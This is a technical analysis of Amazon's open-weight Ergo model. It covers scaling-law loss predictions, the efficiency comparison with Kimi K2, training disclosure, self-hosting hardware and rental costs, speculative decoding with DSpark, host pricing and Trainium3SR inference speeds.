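Pretraining lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss on one token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.99 gives 0.01. Developers average the loss over held-out text, which is not used in training, because a model can do well on familiar text by memorising it.

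A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training grows. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes it as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in training. For compute, a common form is

L(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is the compute, and *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. *A* and *b* set the height and steepness of the curve. When *E* is zero, the law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Developers train a series of small models, find the values of *E*, *A* and *b* that best fit the models' losses, and use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger model.

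Amazon did this for Ergo, with these results:

| Held-out text | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.1562 | 0.1559 | 0.2% |
| Documents | 0.4311 | 0.4301 | 0.2% |

郑 gives the unit only as "NPB", which almost certainly stands for nats per byte. A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm. Dividing by bytes makes the comparison fair between models that split text into different tokens, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. If the unit is nats per byte, Ergo gave the correct next byte a typical probability of 86 per cent in code and 65 per cent in documents. The errors of 0.2 per cent are the same in any unit.

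Extrapolating from smaller runs does not always give such an accurate estimate of a larger run's loss. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, gives the losses of several models trained with one recipe. Raising the compute from 1.1 × 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^23 operations cut the loss on private code from 0.222 to 0.202 bits per byte. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through those two points gives a loss of 0.186 for a run with ten times the compute of the second. The actual loss was 0.194, 4 per cent higher, because the curve was flattening.

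Amazon's result is also more impressive the further Amazon had to extrapolate, but 郑 does not give the sizes of the small models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Amazon's task was much easier if the largest of its small models used, say, a tenth of Ergo's compute.

The close fit is still good evidence that Ergo's unusual design works at full size. Squared ReLU, the normalisation of each expert's output and the gates on the residual stream could have caused problems that did not show up in small models. Serious instability would probably have pushed the loss well above the prediction. The fit doesn't show that these choices were better than the usual ones, since the loss of a worse design can also follow a smooth curve.

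### Loss and ability

A low loss is useful mainly because it gives post-training a better model to start from. Magic tested this with a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its largest model had a loss of 0.587 bits per byte on worked solutions and, after this training, solved 72 per cent of a private set of competition problems. A model trained with the same recipe and a tenth of the compute had a loss of 0.647 and solved 31 per cent.

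When models come from different companies, the one with the lower loss may not solve more problems. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had a loss of 0.619 on the worked solutions, compared with 0.678 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the finished Nemotron solved 27 per cent of the competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek model solved 65 per cent. Magic suspects that NVIDIA's post-training was weaker. Amazon's accurate prediction of Ergo's loss is therefore no substitute for testing whether Ergo can repair a program or finish a long task.

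### The comparison with Kimi K2

Amazon's base model needs 19.6 times less compute than Kimi K2 Base to reach the same loss on code, and 5.9 times less on documents, according to 郑. The article does not explain the calculation, but Magic describes a common method for such comparisons, which starts with an estimate of the older model's compute:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens and 32 billion active parameters. Magic gives a more exact count of 31.7 billion active parameters, so training Kimi K2 took about 2.95 × 10^24 operations.

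The developer measures Kimi K2's loss on held-out text, then uses its own scaling law to find how much compute its own recipe would need to reach the same loss. The multiple is Kimi K2's training compute divided by that amount. If Amazon used this method, its recipe would match Kimi K2's loss on code with about 1.5 × 10^23 operations and its loss on documents with about 5 × 10^23.

The claim is that Amazon got a lower loss for its compute, not that Ergo took less compute to train than Kimi K2. Ergo has more active parameters, and if Amazon also used 15.5 trillion tokens, training it took about 1.7 times as much compute.

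The multiples also make the difference in loss look larger than it is. On the steeper part of Magic's curve, 19.6 times the compute lowers the loss by about 10 per cent, and on the flatter part by only about 5 per cent. A small error in measuring loss can therefore change the multiple a lot. If Amazon's curve is as steep as the steeper part of Magic's, and Amazon measured Kimi K2's loss just 1 per cent too high, the true multiple on code would be about 15. Such errors are a real risk, because Magic found faults in some of the software it used to run other companies' models.

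Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, 17 months before Ergo, and Amazon's own benchmark tables compare Ergo with the much newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. Magic puts the efficiency of Kimi K3, released between those two Kimi versions, at 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. At that ratio, Amazon's advantage over Kimi K3 would be about 8 times on code and 2.4 times on documents, although the ratio may not hold for Amazon's test text.

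Kimi K2 is older than Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its recipe was the most efficient of the three on Magic's private code. Magic's own recipe was 31 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, 47 times as efficient as Nemotron 3 Ultra's and 48 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The two newer models had slightly lower losses but used much more compute. Amazon's multiples might well have been larger against either of them.

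The choice of held-out text can change the result even more. These are Magic's multiples over Kimi K2 on different kinds of text:

| Held-out text | Multiple over Kimi K2 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 16 |
| Physics papers | 29 |
| Private code | 31 |
| Engineering papers | 49 |
| Worked mathematics solutions | 58 |
| Computer science papers | 108 |

Every row compares the same two models, yet the highest multiple is nearly seven times the lowest. Each company chose its own test files, so Magic's higher multiple (31, against Amazon's 19.6) does not mean that Magic trains more efficiently on code.

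One reason for the variation is the mix of training data. A developer that trains mostly on code will get a low loss on code for its compute but do somewhat worse on other subjects. This could explain why Amazon's multiple is more than three times as high for code as for documents. Loss can also fall at different rates on different kinds of text as compute grows. To measure this, *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, and fitted a curve to the ratio of their errors on different kinds of text. When that ratio changes with scale, a multiple that is correct for one amount of compute will be wrong for another.

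The way a developer prepares the test text can also favour its own model. Software that extracts text from documents leaves characteristic line breaks and errors, and a model learns to predict these from its training data. Magic therefore prepared its test text with different software. It also removed passages that matched its own training data, but could not do the same for its competitors' data, which may have given the competitors an advantage. 郑 does not report how Amazon dealt with either problem. Amazon's multiples plausibly indicate large progress since Kimi K2, but outsiders can't check their exact size without the test text and the fitted curve.

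### Data, tokens, compute and chips

Ergo's training compute depends on the number of tokens, for which there is no known figure. By the same formula, each trillion tokens would take 3.3 × 10^23 operations. Several competing developers publish their token counts, from which Magic calculated their compute:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute (operations) |
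|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 31.7 | 15.5 | 2.95 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55.0 | 20 | 6.60 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.9 | 33 | 9.67 × 10^24 |
| Ergo | 55 | unknown | unknown |

If Amazon used between 15.5 and 33 trillion tokens, Ergo's pretraining took between 5 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The upper figure is above 10^25, a threshold that brings extra legal duties in the European Union.

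Little is known about Ergo's training data. The model's Hugging Face page has no tag for a training dataset or a research paper. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* describes the data behind the company's AI services as a group, from voice assistants to developer tools, so it gives little information about any single model. The clearest statement about Ergo's data is that Amazon excluded the data for the tasks in FMR-Bench, its internal test set, from training.

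Amazon is also not known to have said which chips it trained Ergo on. It runs the model on its own Trainium chips, but may have trained it on a different kind.

### Post-training

Amazon calls Ergo "an agentic reasoning model", so its post-training very likely included reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. The method suits programming well because tests can automatically check whether a change to a program works.

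Amazon is not known to have described Ergo's training in the detail that Kimi Team gave for Kimi K2. Kimi K2's post-training included a large-scale process for generating examples of agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. The details missing for Ergo include the kinds of tasks it practised on and how much compute this took. These details would help explain its test results, since a model that has practised on tasks very similar to those in a benchmark will do better on that benchmark than on unfamiliar work.

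Whether Amazon trained Ergo on text written by other models is also unknown. Developers often use this practice, called distillation, because a strong model can produce worked solutions faster and more cheaply than people can. If Amazon did so, some of Ergo's ability could come from another company's model, which would affect how its results are interpreted. Amazon has used distillation before, with one of its own models as the source. Its technical report on Nova Premier, a closed model from 2025, describes that model as a "teacher for model distillation". Magic, by contrast, states that it used no distillation before reinforcement learning.

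### Amazon's earlier record on transparency

Amazon was also secretive about the training of its earlier models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers 0 or 1 on each of 100 questions. In the center's *Amazon Transparency Report* on Nova Premier, Amazon scored 4 on the first 25 questions, which are about data and compute.

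Amazon earned those points for describing in general terms how it acquired and processed its data and why it generated synthetic data, and for stating that it trained the model on AWS. It declined to give the number of tokens, the amount of compute or the length of the training run. It got no point for hardware because it named the chips it used for the Nova family (its own Trainium1 and NVIDIA's A100 and H100) but not how many.

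Ergo does not appear to be much of an improvement over Nova Premier on these questions. Anyone can now examine the model's weights, which was impossible with Nova Premier, but the weights don't reveal what text the model was trained on. The comparison with Kimi K2 would not earn the point for compute, because Stanford CRFM asks for the total number of operations, to at least one significant figure.

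European law may lead Amazon to disclose a little more. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training content. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin evaluates these summaries, and its *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) covers one that Amazon last updated in July 2026. AIAL rated that summary 88 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness. AIAL's separate entry, *Amazon Nova 2*, links to the same model but lists no summary, possibly because AIAL looked before Amazon had published one. A similar summary for Ergo would describe the main sources of its data, but companies report the amount of text on the official form only in broad ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

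## Running the model on one's own hardware, and what it costs

Anyone may download Ergo, but a server to run it needs at least four or eight NVIDIA data-centre chips. Most users will pay less through Bedrock. If a B200 chip rents for $5 an hour, renting eight becomes cheaper than Bedrock only above about 22 billion tokens a month, or 52 billion if most of the input comes from a cache.

### Why every expert has to be in memory

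Loading only the routed experts that each token needs would save memory but be far too slow. The router chooses a layer's experts only when the token reaches that layer, so generation would have to pause 63 times per token to load them. In the smallest published version of Ergo, the routed experts for one token take up 18 gigabytes. A fast solid-state drive reads about 14 gigabytes per second, so loading them would take 1.3 seconds per token. Loading them from main memory, over a link that carries about 64 gigabytes per second, would still limit the model to fewer than four tokens per second. By comparison, a B200 reads its own memory at about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

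A server with many users would gain even less from loading experts selectively. If the router spreads tokens evenly, the share of a layer's experts that *n* tokens use is

1 − (31/32)^*n*

With 64 conversations that each generate one token at a time, every step uses about 87 per cent of the experts.

NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) draws the same conclusion about GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. All the model's weights must fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, and NVIDIA had to link two workstations to hold them.

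### The three versions of the weights

Amazon publishes Ergo in MXFP4 (626 GB), MXFP8 (1.17 TB) and BF16 (2.22 TB). MXFP8 works like MXFP4 but stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 4. The versions differ only in how they store the routed experts. According to 郑, attention and the shared experts stay in BF16, and the two vocabulary tables (the starting lists and the output layer) stay in FP32.

The sizes of the parts follow from the model's dimensions:

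| Part | Format in the MXFP4 version | Size (GB) | Read for one token (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | MXFP4 | 575 | 18 |
| Attention | BF16 | 19 | 19 |
| Shared experts | BF16 | 17 | 17 |
| Starting lists | FP32 | 8.6 | almost none |
| Output layer | FP32 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Routers and first layer's network (estimate) | BF16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | | 630 | 64 |

The total is 4 GB above the published size. If one of the two vocabulary tables were in BF16, the difference would disappear.

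Compressing the remaining parts to 4 bits would save only about 43 GB. It would also be riskier, because every token passes through them, whereas an error in one routed expert affects about one token in 32. But leaving them uncompressed slows generation, because they account for nearly three-quarters of the data the GPUs read to generate each token, despite making up less than a tenth of the file.

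FriendliAI lists a compressed version of Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, that also uses MXFP4 only for the routed experts. No published test appears to compare Ergo's accuracy in the three formats, so it is unclear how much accuracy the 4-bit version loses. The BF16 version is mainly useful for fine-tuning, because training changes the weights by amounts too small to represent in 4 bits.

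### What hardware it needs

The MXFP4 version needs at least four GB300 or eight B200 GPUs, according to the guide from SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Cornelißen reports this minimum in *Amazon Ergo: Was die Lizenz erlaubt* (2026) and concludes that self-hosting makes sense mainly for companies that already own or rent such servers.

A GB300 has about 288 GB of memory per GPU and a B200 about 180 GB, which leaves this much room for the KV cache:

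| Version | Four GB300s (1,152 GB) | Eight B200s (1,440 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 526 GB left | 814 GB left |
| MXFP8 | does not fit | 270 GB left |
| BF16 | does not fit | does not fit |

A full million-token conversation needs about 34 GB of cache, so the minimum configurations have room for at most 15 or 23 of them, and fewer in practice because the software also needs working memory. Four B200s could hold the weights, but the remaining 94 GB would fit only two such conversations. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model of similar size, has similar needs. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) recommends an eight-GPU server with more than 1 TB of GPU memory.

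Much cheaper hardware can hold Ergo if speed matters less. The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster (2025)* (2026) reports that Ergo ran on eight linked DGX Sparks, NVIDIA desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. The report is second-hand and gets some details wrong, including the claim that most buyers are still waiting for these machines. But eight of them do have enough memory, and NVIDIA (2026) had already described running models of this class on that many.

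The Homelab Bench estimates that eight DGX Sparks cost $24,000, or $3,000 each. NVIDIA launched the machine at $3,999, so about $32,000 before networking is more realistic. Each machine reads its memory at about 273 gigabytes per second. Even if the eight shared the work perfectly, reading 64 GB for every token would limit them to about 34 tokens per second for a single user. That is usable for chat but slow for an agent that may write hundreds of thousands of tokens.

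### Software support

Amazon named SGLang and vLLM as the programs for serving Ergo. TechCrunch, as quoted by Slashdot, questioned how easy this would be at first, because Amazon had optimised the model for its own chips. Cornelißen found that, as of 2 December, only a pre-release version of vLLM could run Ergo. This is normal for a new model. When the vLLM project added MiniMax-M3.1-Flash in October, it offered a special build on the first day and expected the code to reach its regular nightly builds about a week later.

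llama.cpp, the program that many people use to run compressed models on personal computers, did not support Ergo at all. Support requires new code for the parts of Ergo that differ from other models, such as the normalisation inside each expert. Even with that code, few personal computers would have enough memory.

### One GPU program for the whole expert layer

A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. In a straightforward implementation, an expert layer needs several kernels in a row, and each one writes its results to memory for the next to read. Amazon and vLLM wrote a single kernel for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, that does all of this work in one launch. 郑 calls it DeepGEMM MegaMoE. It combines these steps:

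1. It sends each token's list to the GPUs that hold its eight experts. With 32 of a layer's 256 experts on each of eight GPUs, a token's experts are on about five different GPUs on average.
2. It runs the routed experts, using low-precision arithmetic.
3. The kernel normalises each expert's output separately.
4. It runs the shared expert.
5. It returns the outputs to the GPU that is handling the token, multiplies them by the router's weights and adds them up.

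Combining the steps saves time because intermediate results are written to and read from memory less often. A GPU can also work on some tokens while others are still in transit. Launching fewer kernels saves time too. Suppose a layer needed five launches that each took 2 microseconds. Over 63 layers, that would add 0.63 milliseconds to every pass through the model, and using a single launch per layer would save 0.5 milliseconds. At 400 passes per second, each pass can take only 2.5 milliseconds.

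Another change reduces how much the GPUs communicate between layers. When several GPUs share the work of a layer, they often finish with an all-reduce, which adds up their partial results and gives every GPU a full copy of the total. In Ergo's software, each GPU keeps the residual stream for its own share of the tokens. The expert layer returns its results split the same way, which avoids an extra all-reduce.

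郑 gives no measurement of how much the fused kernel speeds up Ergo. The closest evidence is from MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, for which vLLM improved a similar kernel by adding the shared expert to it and freeing on-chip memory sooner. While the model was reading its input, the kernel took 20 per cent less time, but the model as a whole processed only 7 per cent more tokens per second, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about a third of the total time. Both gains are over an earlier fused version, so they probably understate the benefit over separate kernels.

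### Drafting several tokens and checking them at once

A language model normally needs one full pass for every token it generates. For a single user, the GPUs spend most of each pass reading weights from memory, and they could do far more arithmetic with each weight they read. Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity. A small network drafts several tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. It can do this because the draft supplies the earlier tokens that each position needs.

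vLLM's *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs* (2026) explains that the method preserves the full model's output behaviour. The check goes from left to right. If the draft network gave a token the probability *q* and the full model gives it *p*, the software accepts the token with probability

min(1, *p*/*q*)

After the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and replaces the rejected token with one that the draft network had given too low a probability. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token without another pass, because it has already computed the probabilities for the position after the draft.

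For example, suppose the next token can only be "return" or "print". The draft network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the full model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The network drafts "return" 80 per cent of the time, and the software accepts it in three-quarters of those cases, or 60 per cent overall. When the software rejects "return", it writes "print", which raises that token's share from 20 to 40 per cent. Both tokens now appear exactly as often as they would with the full model alone.

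The gain depends on how often the full model agrees with the draft. If the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability *a*, a draft of *k* tokens yields on average

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

tokens per pass. A draft of seven yields 4.2 tokens at an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, but only 2.5 at 60 per cent.

### How DSpark writes the draft

Ergo has five extra layers for drafting, which use a method called DSpark. A drafting network that writes one token at a time is slow, while one that predicts all positions at once can produce combinations that make no sense. If a line of code could begin with "for item" or "while True", independent predictions might give "for True". The method combines the two approaches to avoid this problem, which *DSpark* (2026) describes as having to average over possible continuations.

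*From Chains to Trees* (2026) describes the two stages. First, a small network takes the last confirmed token followed by placeholders for the tokens to come, and scores the possible tokens for every position in one pass. Then a second component, the Markov head, goes through the positions in order and adjusts the scores at each one based on the token just before it. For example, after "for", it can raise the score of "item" and lower that of "True".

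The Markov head needs a numerical adjustment for every pair of tokens. With Ergo's vocabulary of 262,144, a table of these would have 69 billion entries, more than Ergo's active parameters. DSpark instead gives each token two short lists of numbers, one for when it comes first in a pair and one for when it comes second. To get the adjustment for a pair, it multiplies the two relevant lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With lists of 256 numbers, for example, the Markov head would need 134 million parameters.

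DSpark also has a confidence head that estimates whether the full model will accept a drafted token, so the software can stop a draft early when the rest would probably be wasted. *TreeSpark* (2026) describes the head as a sigmoid score computed from the draft network's state and the preceding token.

Bugs in the drafting software are easy to miss because the full model's check keeps them from affecting the answer. *TreeSpark* gives an example in which the draft network's predictions are off by one position, but the Markov head alone can produce enough plausible tokens for the system to seem to work. The server still produces correct text, but more slowly than it should.

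DSpark makes Ergo generate text nearly three times as fast, according to 郑. With a seven-token draft, that would require an acceptance rate of about 68 per cent if checking took no extra time. But checking does take extra time in a mixture of experts, because different tokens need different experts. If the tokens' experts were unrelated, checking eight tokens would make the GPUs read about 175 GB of weights instead of 64 GB, and a single user would need more than three accepted tokens per pass to get a threefold speed-up. On a busy server, the extra reading is small because other users' tokens already need most of the experts, but the GPUs also have less spare computing capacity.

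郑 does not give the conditions behind the threefold figure, and people who run Ergo on their own hardware may get a different result. In vLLM's tests on AMD GPUs, the effect varied with the drafting method, the length of the draft, the model and the kind of work. For MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which also uses DSpark, vLLM recommends drafting seven tokens at a time on NVIDIA GPUs and three on AMD GPUs.

### What hosts charge

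Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (金, 2026, *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*). Cached input, which is text whose KV cache the host has kept from earlier processing, costs $0.03 per million tokens.

On 3 December, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* listed nine offers from seven companies, since Amazon and InferenceNet had two each. InferenceNet's two had the same prices. All prices are in dollars per million tokens:

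| Host | Input | Cached input | Output | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceNet | 0.90 | 0.027 | 2.70 | full |
| Amazon Bedrock, global | 1.00 | 0.03 | 3.00 | full |
| Morph | 1.00 | 0.03 | 3.00 | full |
| Pareto Inference | 1.00 | 0.03 | 3.00 | full |
| Featherless | 1.00 | 0.03 | 3.00 | a quarter |
| Io Net | 1.00 | 0.08 | 3.00 | full |
| Reka | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.00 | full |
| Amazon Bedrock, US only | 1.10 | 0.033 | 3.30 | full |

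Most of the other hosts have matched Amazon's price. All the hosts that state a format use a 4-bit version, but Amazon and Reka do not state theirs.

A job with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens costs $16 on Bedrock, $10 for input and $6 for output. If all the input were cached, the input would cost $0.30 and the whole job $6.30. The actual cost would be higher, because the host charges full price the first time it processes any text. With all input cached, the same job would cost $5.67 at InferenceNet and $7 at Reka.

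Agents come close to the lower limit because they send the whole history again at every step. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of 50 steps sends 3.45 million input tokens in total, but only 118,000 of them are new. Caching cuts the input cost from $3.45 to about $0.22. In this example, 97 per cent of the input is cached. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a similar rate, more than 95 per cent, for programming agents.

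### When renting GPUs becomes cheaper

The point at which renting eight B200s costs less than Bedrock depends mostly on the rental price and the share of cached input. The estimates below assume five input tokens for every output token, as in the example above, and a server rented for all 730 hours of the month. They leave out staff, storage and a spare server for breakdowns. Rental prices vary widely between suppliers and contracts, so the table gives three.

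| Price per B200 per hour | Monthly rent for eight | Break-even, no caching | Break-even, 95% of input cached | Output speed needed with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $17,520 | 13 billion tokens | 31 billion tokens | 2,000 per second |
| $5 | $29,200 | 22 billion tokens | 52 billion tokens | 3,300 per second |
| $10 | $58,400 | 44 billion tokens | 103 billion tokens | 6,600 per second |

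Caching raises the break-even point because it makes Bedrock much cheaper. The column with caching is the realistic one for agents. As a cross-check, Amazon puts the average cost of its internal software tasks at $1.41 each, so $29,200 a month would pay for about 20,700 such tasks, or 680 a day.

The server also has to be fast enough. With 64 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, eight B200s would read about 750 GB of weights and cache for every step. At full memory bandwidth, they could generate about 5,400 tokens per second without speculative decoding, but real servers fall well short of that limit. The $5 case is therefore plausible, but only on a busy, well-tuned server. The $10 case would need more simultaneous conversations or a very effective draft network.

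The server would also be slower for each user. Each of the 64 users would get about 50 of its 3,300 tokens per second, compared with more than 400 on Bedrock. Few companies have steady demand at night and at weekends, and a team that rented the server all month but used it for only 200 hours would have to generate 12,000 tokens per second in those hours to break even at $5.

This supports Gupta's view, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, that self-hosting usually costs more and that companies accept the expense to keep control of their data. Fine-tuning can be another reason to self-host. Bedrock lets customers upload their own models, but only if the design is on a fixed list. In August, *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) found that none of five leading Chinese open-weight models qualified. Unless Amazon has added Ergo's design to the list, a company that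 fine-tunes Ergo will need its own servers or another host, however much it uses the model.

### Where the data goes

Bedrock does not store customers' data or use it for training, according to the AWS documentation that Cornelißen cites. This presumably refers to lasting storage, since a host must keep the processed text at least briefly between requests to offer the discount for cached input. The other hosts have their own rules.

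European customers can't currently keep their requests within the European Union when they use Ergo on Bedrock. In AWS's European regions, such as Frankfurt and Zurich, Ergo is available only through global routing, which may send a request to a data centre anywhere in the world. American customers can restrict processing to the United States by paying 10 per cent more.

EU data protection law allows personal data to be sent abroad only under certain conditions, and some companies' contracts or internal rules are stricter. A company that must keep its data in the EU can run Ergo there on its own or rented GPUs, at the costs above, or look for another host that guarantees processing in Europe.

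## Amazon's chips and the 2,200-token-per-second mode

Ergo writes more than 400 tokens per second on Bedrock, where it runs on Amazon's Trainium3 chips. In Turbo mode it reaches up to 2,200, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026). Turbo runs on Trainium3SR, which adds a second kind of chip with much faster memory. At that speed, Ergo's longest possible answer, 128,000 tokens, would take just under a minute instead of more than five minutes. Both speeds are Amazon's figures. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, and Amazon has not announced a price for Turbo.

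### Why writing is slower than reading

A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them together and use each weight many times each time they read it from memory. In decode, the model writes its answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so for a single user the chips must read the weights again for every token, or for every few tokens with speculative decoding.

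A rough calculation shows how different the two phases are. A Trainium3 chip reads its main memory at 4.9 terabytes (TB) per second, according to AWS, and can do about 2.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. If one chip could hold all of Ergo and ran at full efficiency, the times would be:

| Work | Operations | Time for arithmetic | Weights read | Time for reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | 1,100 trillion | 440 ms | 620 GB | 127 ms |
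| Write one token | 0.11 trillion | 0.04 ms | 64 GB | 13 ms |

Arithmetic takes more than three times as long as reading the weights when the model processes the prompt. When it generates a single new token, reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so a chip with more computing power but the same memory would generate tokens hardly any faster.

Hosts reduce this waste by writing answers for many users at once, so that each reading of a weight serves all of them. vLLM (2026) measured speeds on NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs, using models with DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. Each GPU processed 26,200 prompt tokens per second in prefill and wrote 10,100 tokens per second in decode. The gap is only 2.6-fold because many conversations shared the work. Making any one conversation faster still requires chips that read the weights faster.

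### Trainium3

Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025 for training and running models. Each chip has 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. NVIDIA's GB300 has twice as much memory per GPU and reads it at 8 TB per second. Amazon compensates by linking many chips. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists the largest server with 20.7 TB of memory and a total bandwidth of 706 TB per second, which corresponds to 144 chips.

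Five Trainium3 chips are enough to hold Ergo's compressed weights. Together they read 24.5 TB per second, which would limit a single user to about 380 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Amazon's standard speed is therefore plausible on a modest number of chips. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half that speed.

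Energy use is harder to compare. AWS says Trainium3 servers produce more than five times as many output tokens per megawatt as its older Trainium2 servers, but that figure doesn't compare them with NVIDIA's hardware. Tom's Hardware lists a power limit of 1,200 to 1,400 watts each for NVIDIA's chips.

The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public comparison of hardware for running language models. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that in InferenceX, Trainium3 generates tokens at about the same cost as NVIDIA's GB300, and sometimes at a lower cost. These results are for GLM-5.3, so they support Amazon's general claims about the chip but don't confirm either of Ergo's speeds.

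### What the second chip does

The new chip in Trainium3SR stores data in static random-access memory (SRAM), on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic. Data travels a very short distance, and many parts of the chip can read their own memory at the same time, whereas data from HBM has to pass through a limited number of connections to the processor. But SRAM takes up more space. It usually needs six transistors for each bit, while HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor, so a chip can hold far less of it. Trainium3 also has some SRAM, 32 MB in each of its eight cores, as a small working area.

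Dotson explains that in Trainium3SR, Trainium3 handles prefill and the SRAM chip handles decode. The system has to pass the prompt's KV cache from Trainium3 to the SRAM chip. Ergo's cache takes 32 KiB per token, or 3.3 GB for a 100,000-token prompt. If the link carried 100 GB per second, the transfer would take about 33 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

Amazon does not appear to have published the SRAM chip's capacity or power use. The only public hint about its bandwidth is the headline of LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026), which calls the memory 58 times faster. If the comparison is with the HBM on one Trainium3, its bandwidth is about 284 TB per second.

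Ergo's weights take up 626 GB and each chip has 0.5 GB of SRAM, so holding all the weights in SRAM would take about 1,250 chips. Amazon could instead keep the routed experts in Trainium3's HBM and put only the 46 GB that every token uses in SRAM, which would take about 90 chips. It is unclear which approach Amazon uses.

### How much bandwidth 2,200 tokens per second needs

If Amazon stores the weights in the same formats as the MXFP4 file and generates one token per pass, Turbo has to read 64 GB of weights 2,200 times a second, or about 141 TB per second. That is as much as 29 Trainium3 chips can read at full speed. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, Turbo has to read about 47 TB per second, which would take ten chips.

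Amazon may use smaller formats internally, which would reduce the amount further:

| Formats | Weights per pass | Bandwidth at one token per pass | Bandwidth at three tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the MXFP4 file | 64 GB | 141 TB/s | 47 TB/s |
| Routed experts in 4 bits, the rest in 8 | 39 GB | 86 TB/s | 29 TB/s |
| Everything in 4 bits | 29 GB | 64 TB/s | 21 TB/s |

The last column is too optimistic for a mixture of experts, because it assumes all the tokens in a draft use the same experts. If their experts were unrelated, each check of eight tokens would read about 175 GB, and three tokens per pass would require 128 TB per second, hardly less than without drafting. The true figure is probably in between.

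Amazon's largest Trainium3 server has enough total memory bandwidth for Turbo, since even 141 TB per second is only a fifth of what it can read. Reaching Turbo's speed without a new chip is still difficult because the chips have to exchange results in every layer. At 2,200 tokens per second and three tokens per pass, each pass can take at most 1.36 milliseconds, which leaves 21 microseconds for each of Ergo's 64 layers. Adding chips shortens the time for reading weights but not the time for these exchanges. If the exchanges took 10 microseconds per layer, they would take nearly half of each pass.

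Each SRAM chip holds so little data that a system may need many of them, and they have to exchange results. Fast links between the chips are therefore as important as fast memory. If the memory really is 58 times faster than Trainium3's, the much smaller gain in Ergo's speed suggests that communication and other work take up most of the time in Turbo mode.

Long texts should also lower the speed, since the global attention layers read the KV cache on every pass. With a full context window, the cache adds 34 GB to the 64 GB of weights. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, a system that wrote 2,200 tokens per second after a short prompt would write about 1,400 with a full window. Dotson describes 2,200 as a peak speed.

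### Whether other models would gain as much

Amazon says it designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together, Mzekandaba reports. The model and hardware teams both work under Peter DeSantis, according to Amazon. It is less clear which parts of the model the hardware influenced.

The most likely candidate is squared ReLU. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) says its benefits are mostly in system performance. Squared ReLU sets negative matches to exactly zero, so a chip could skip the corresponding weights in W_down. If 80 per cent of the matches were zero, the chip could skip 40 per cent of each expert's weights, which would cut the 64 GB per token to about 50 GB. The saving shrinks when the chip processes several tokens together, because each token has its zeros in different places. It is not known how many zeros Ergo produces or whether Amazon's chips skip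 them.

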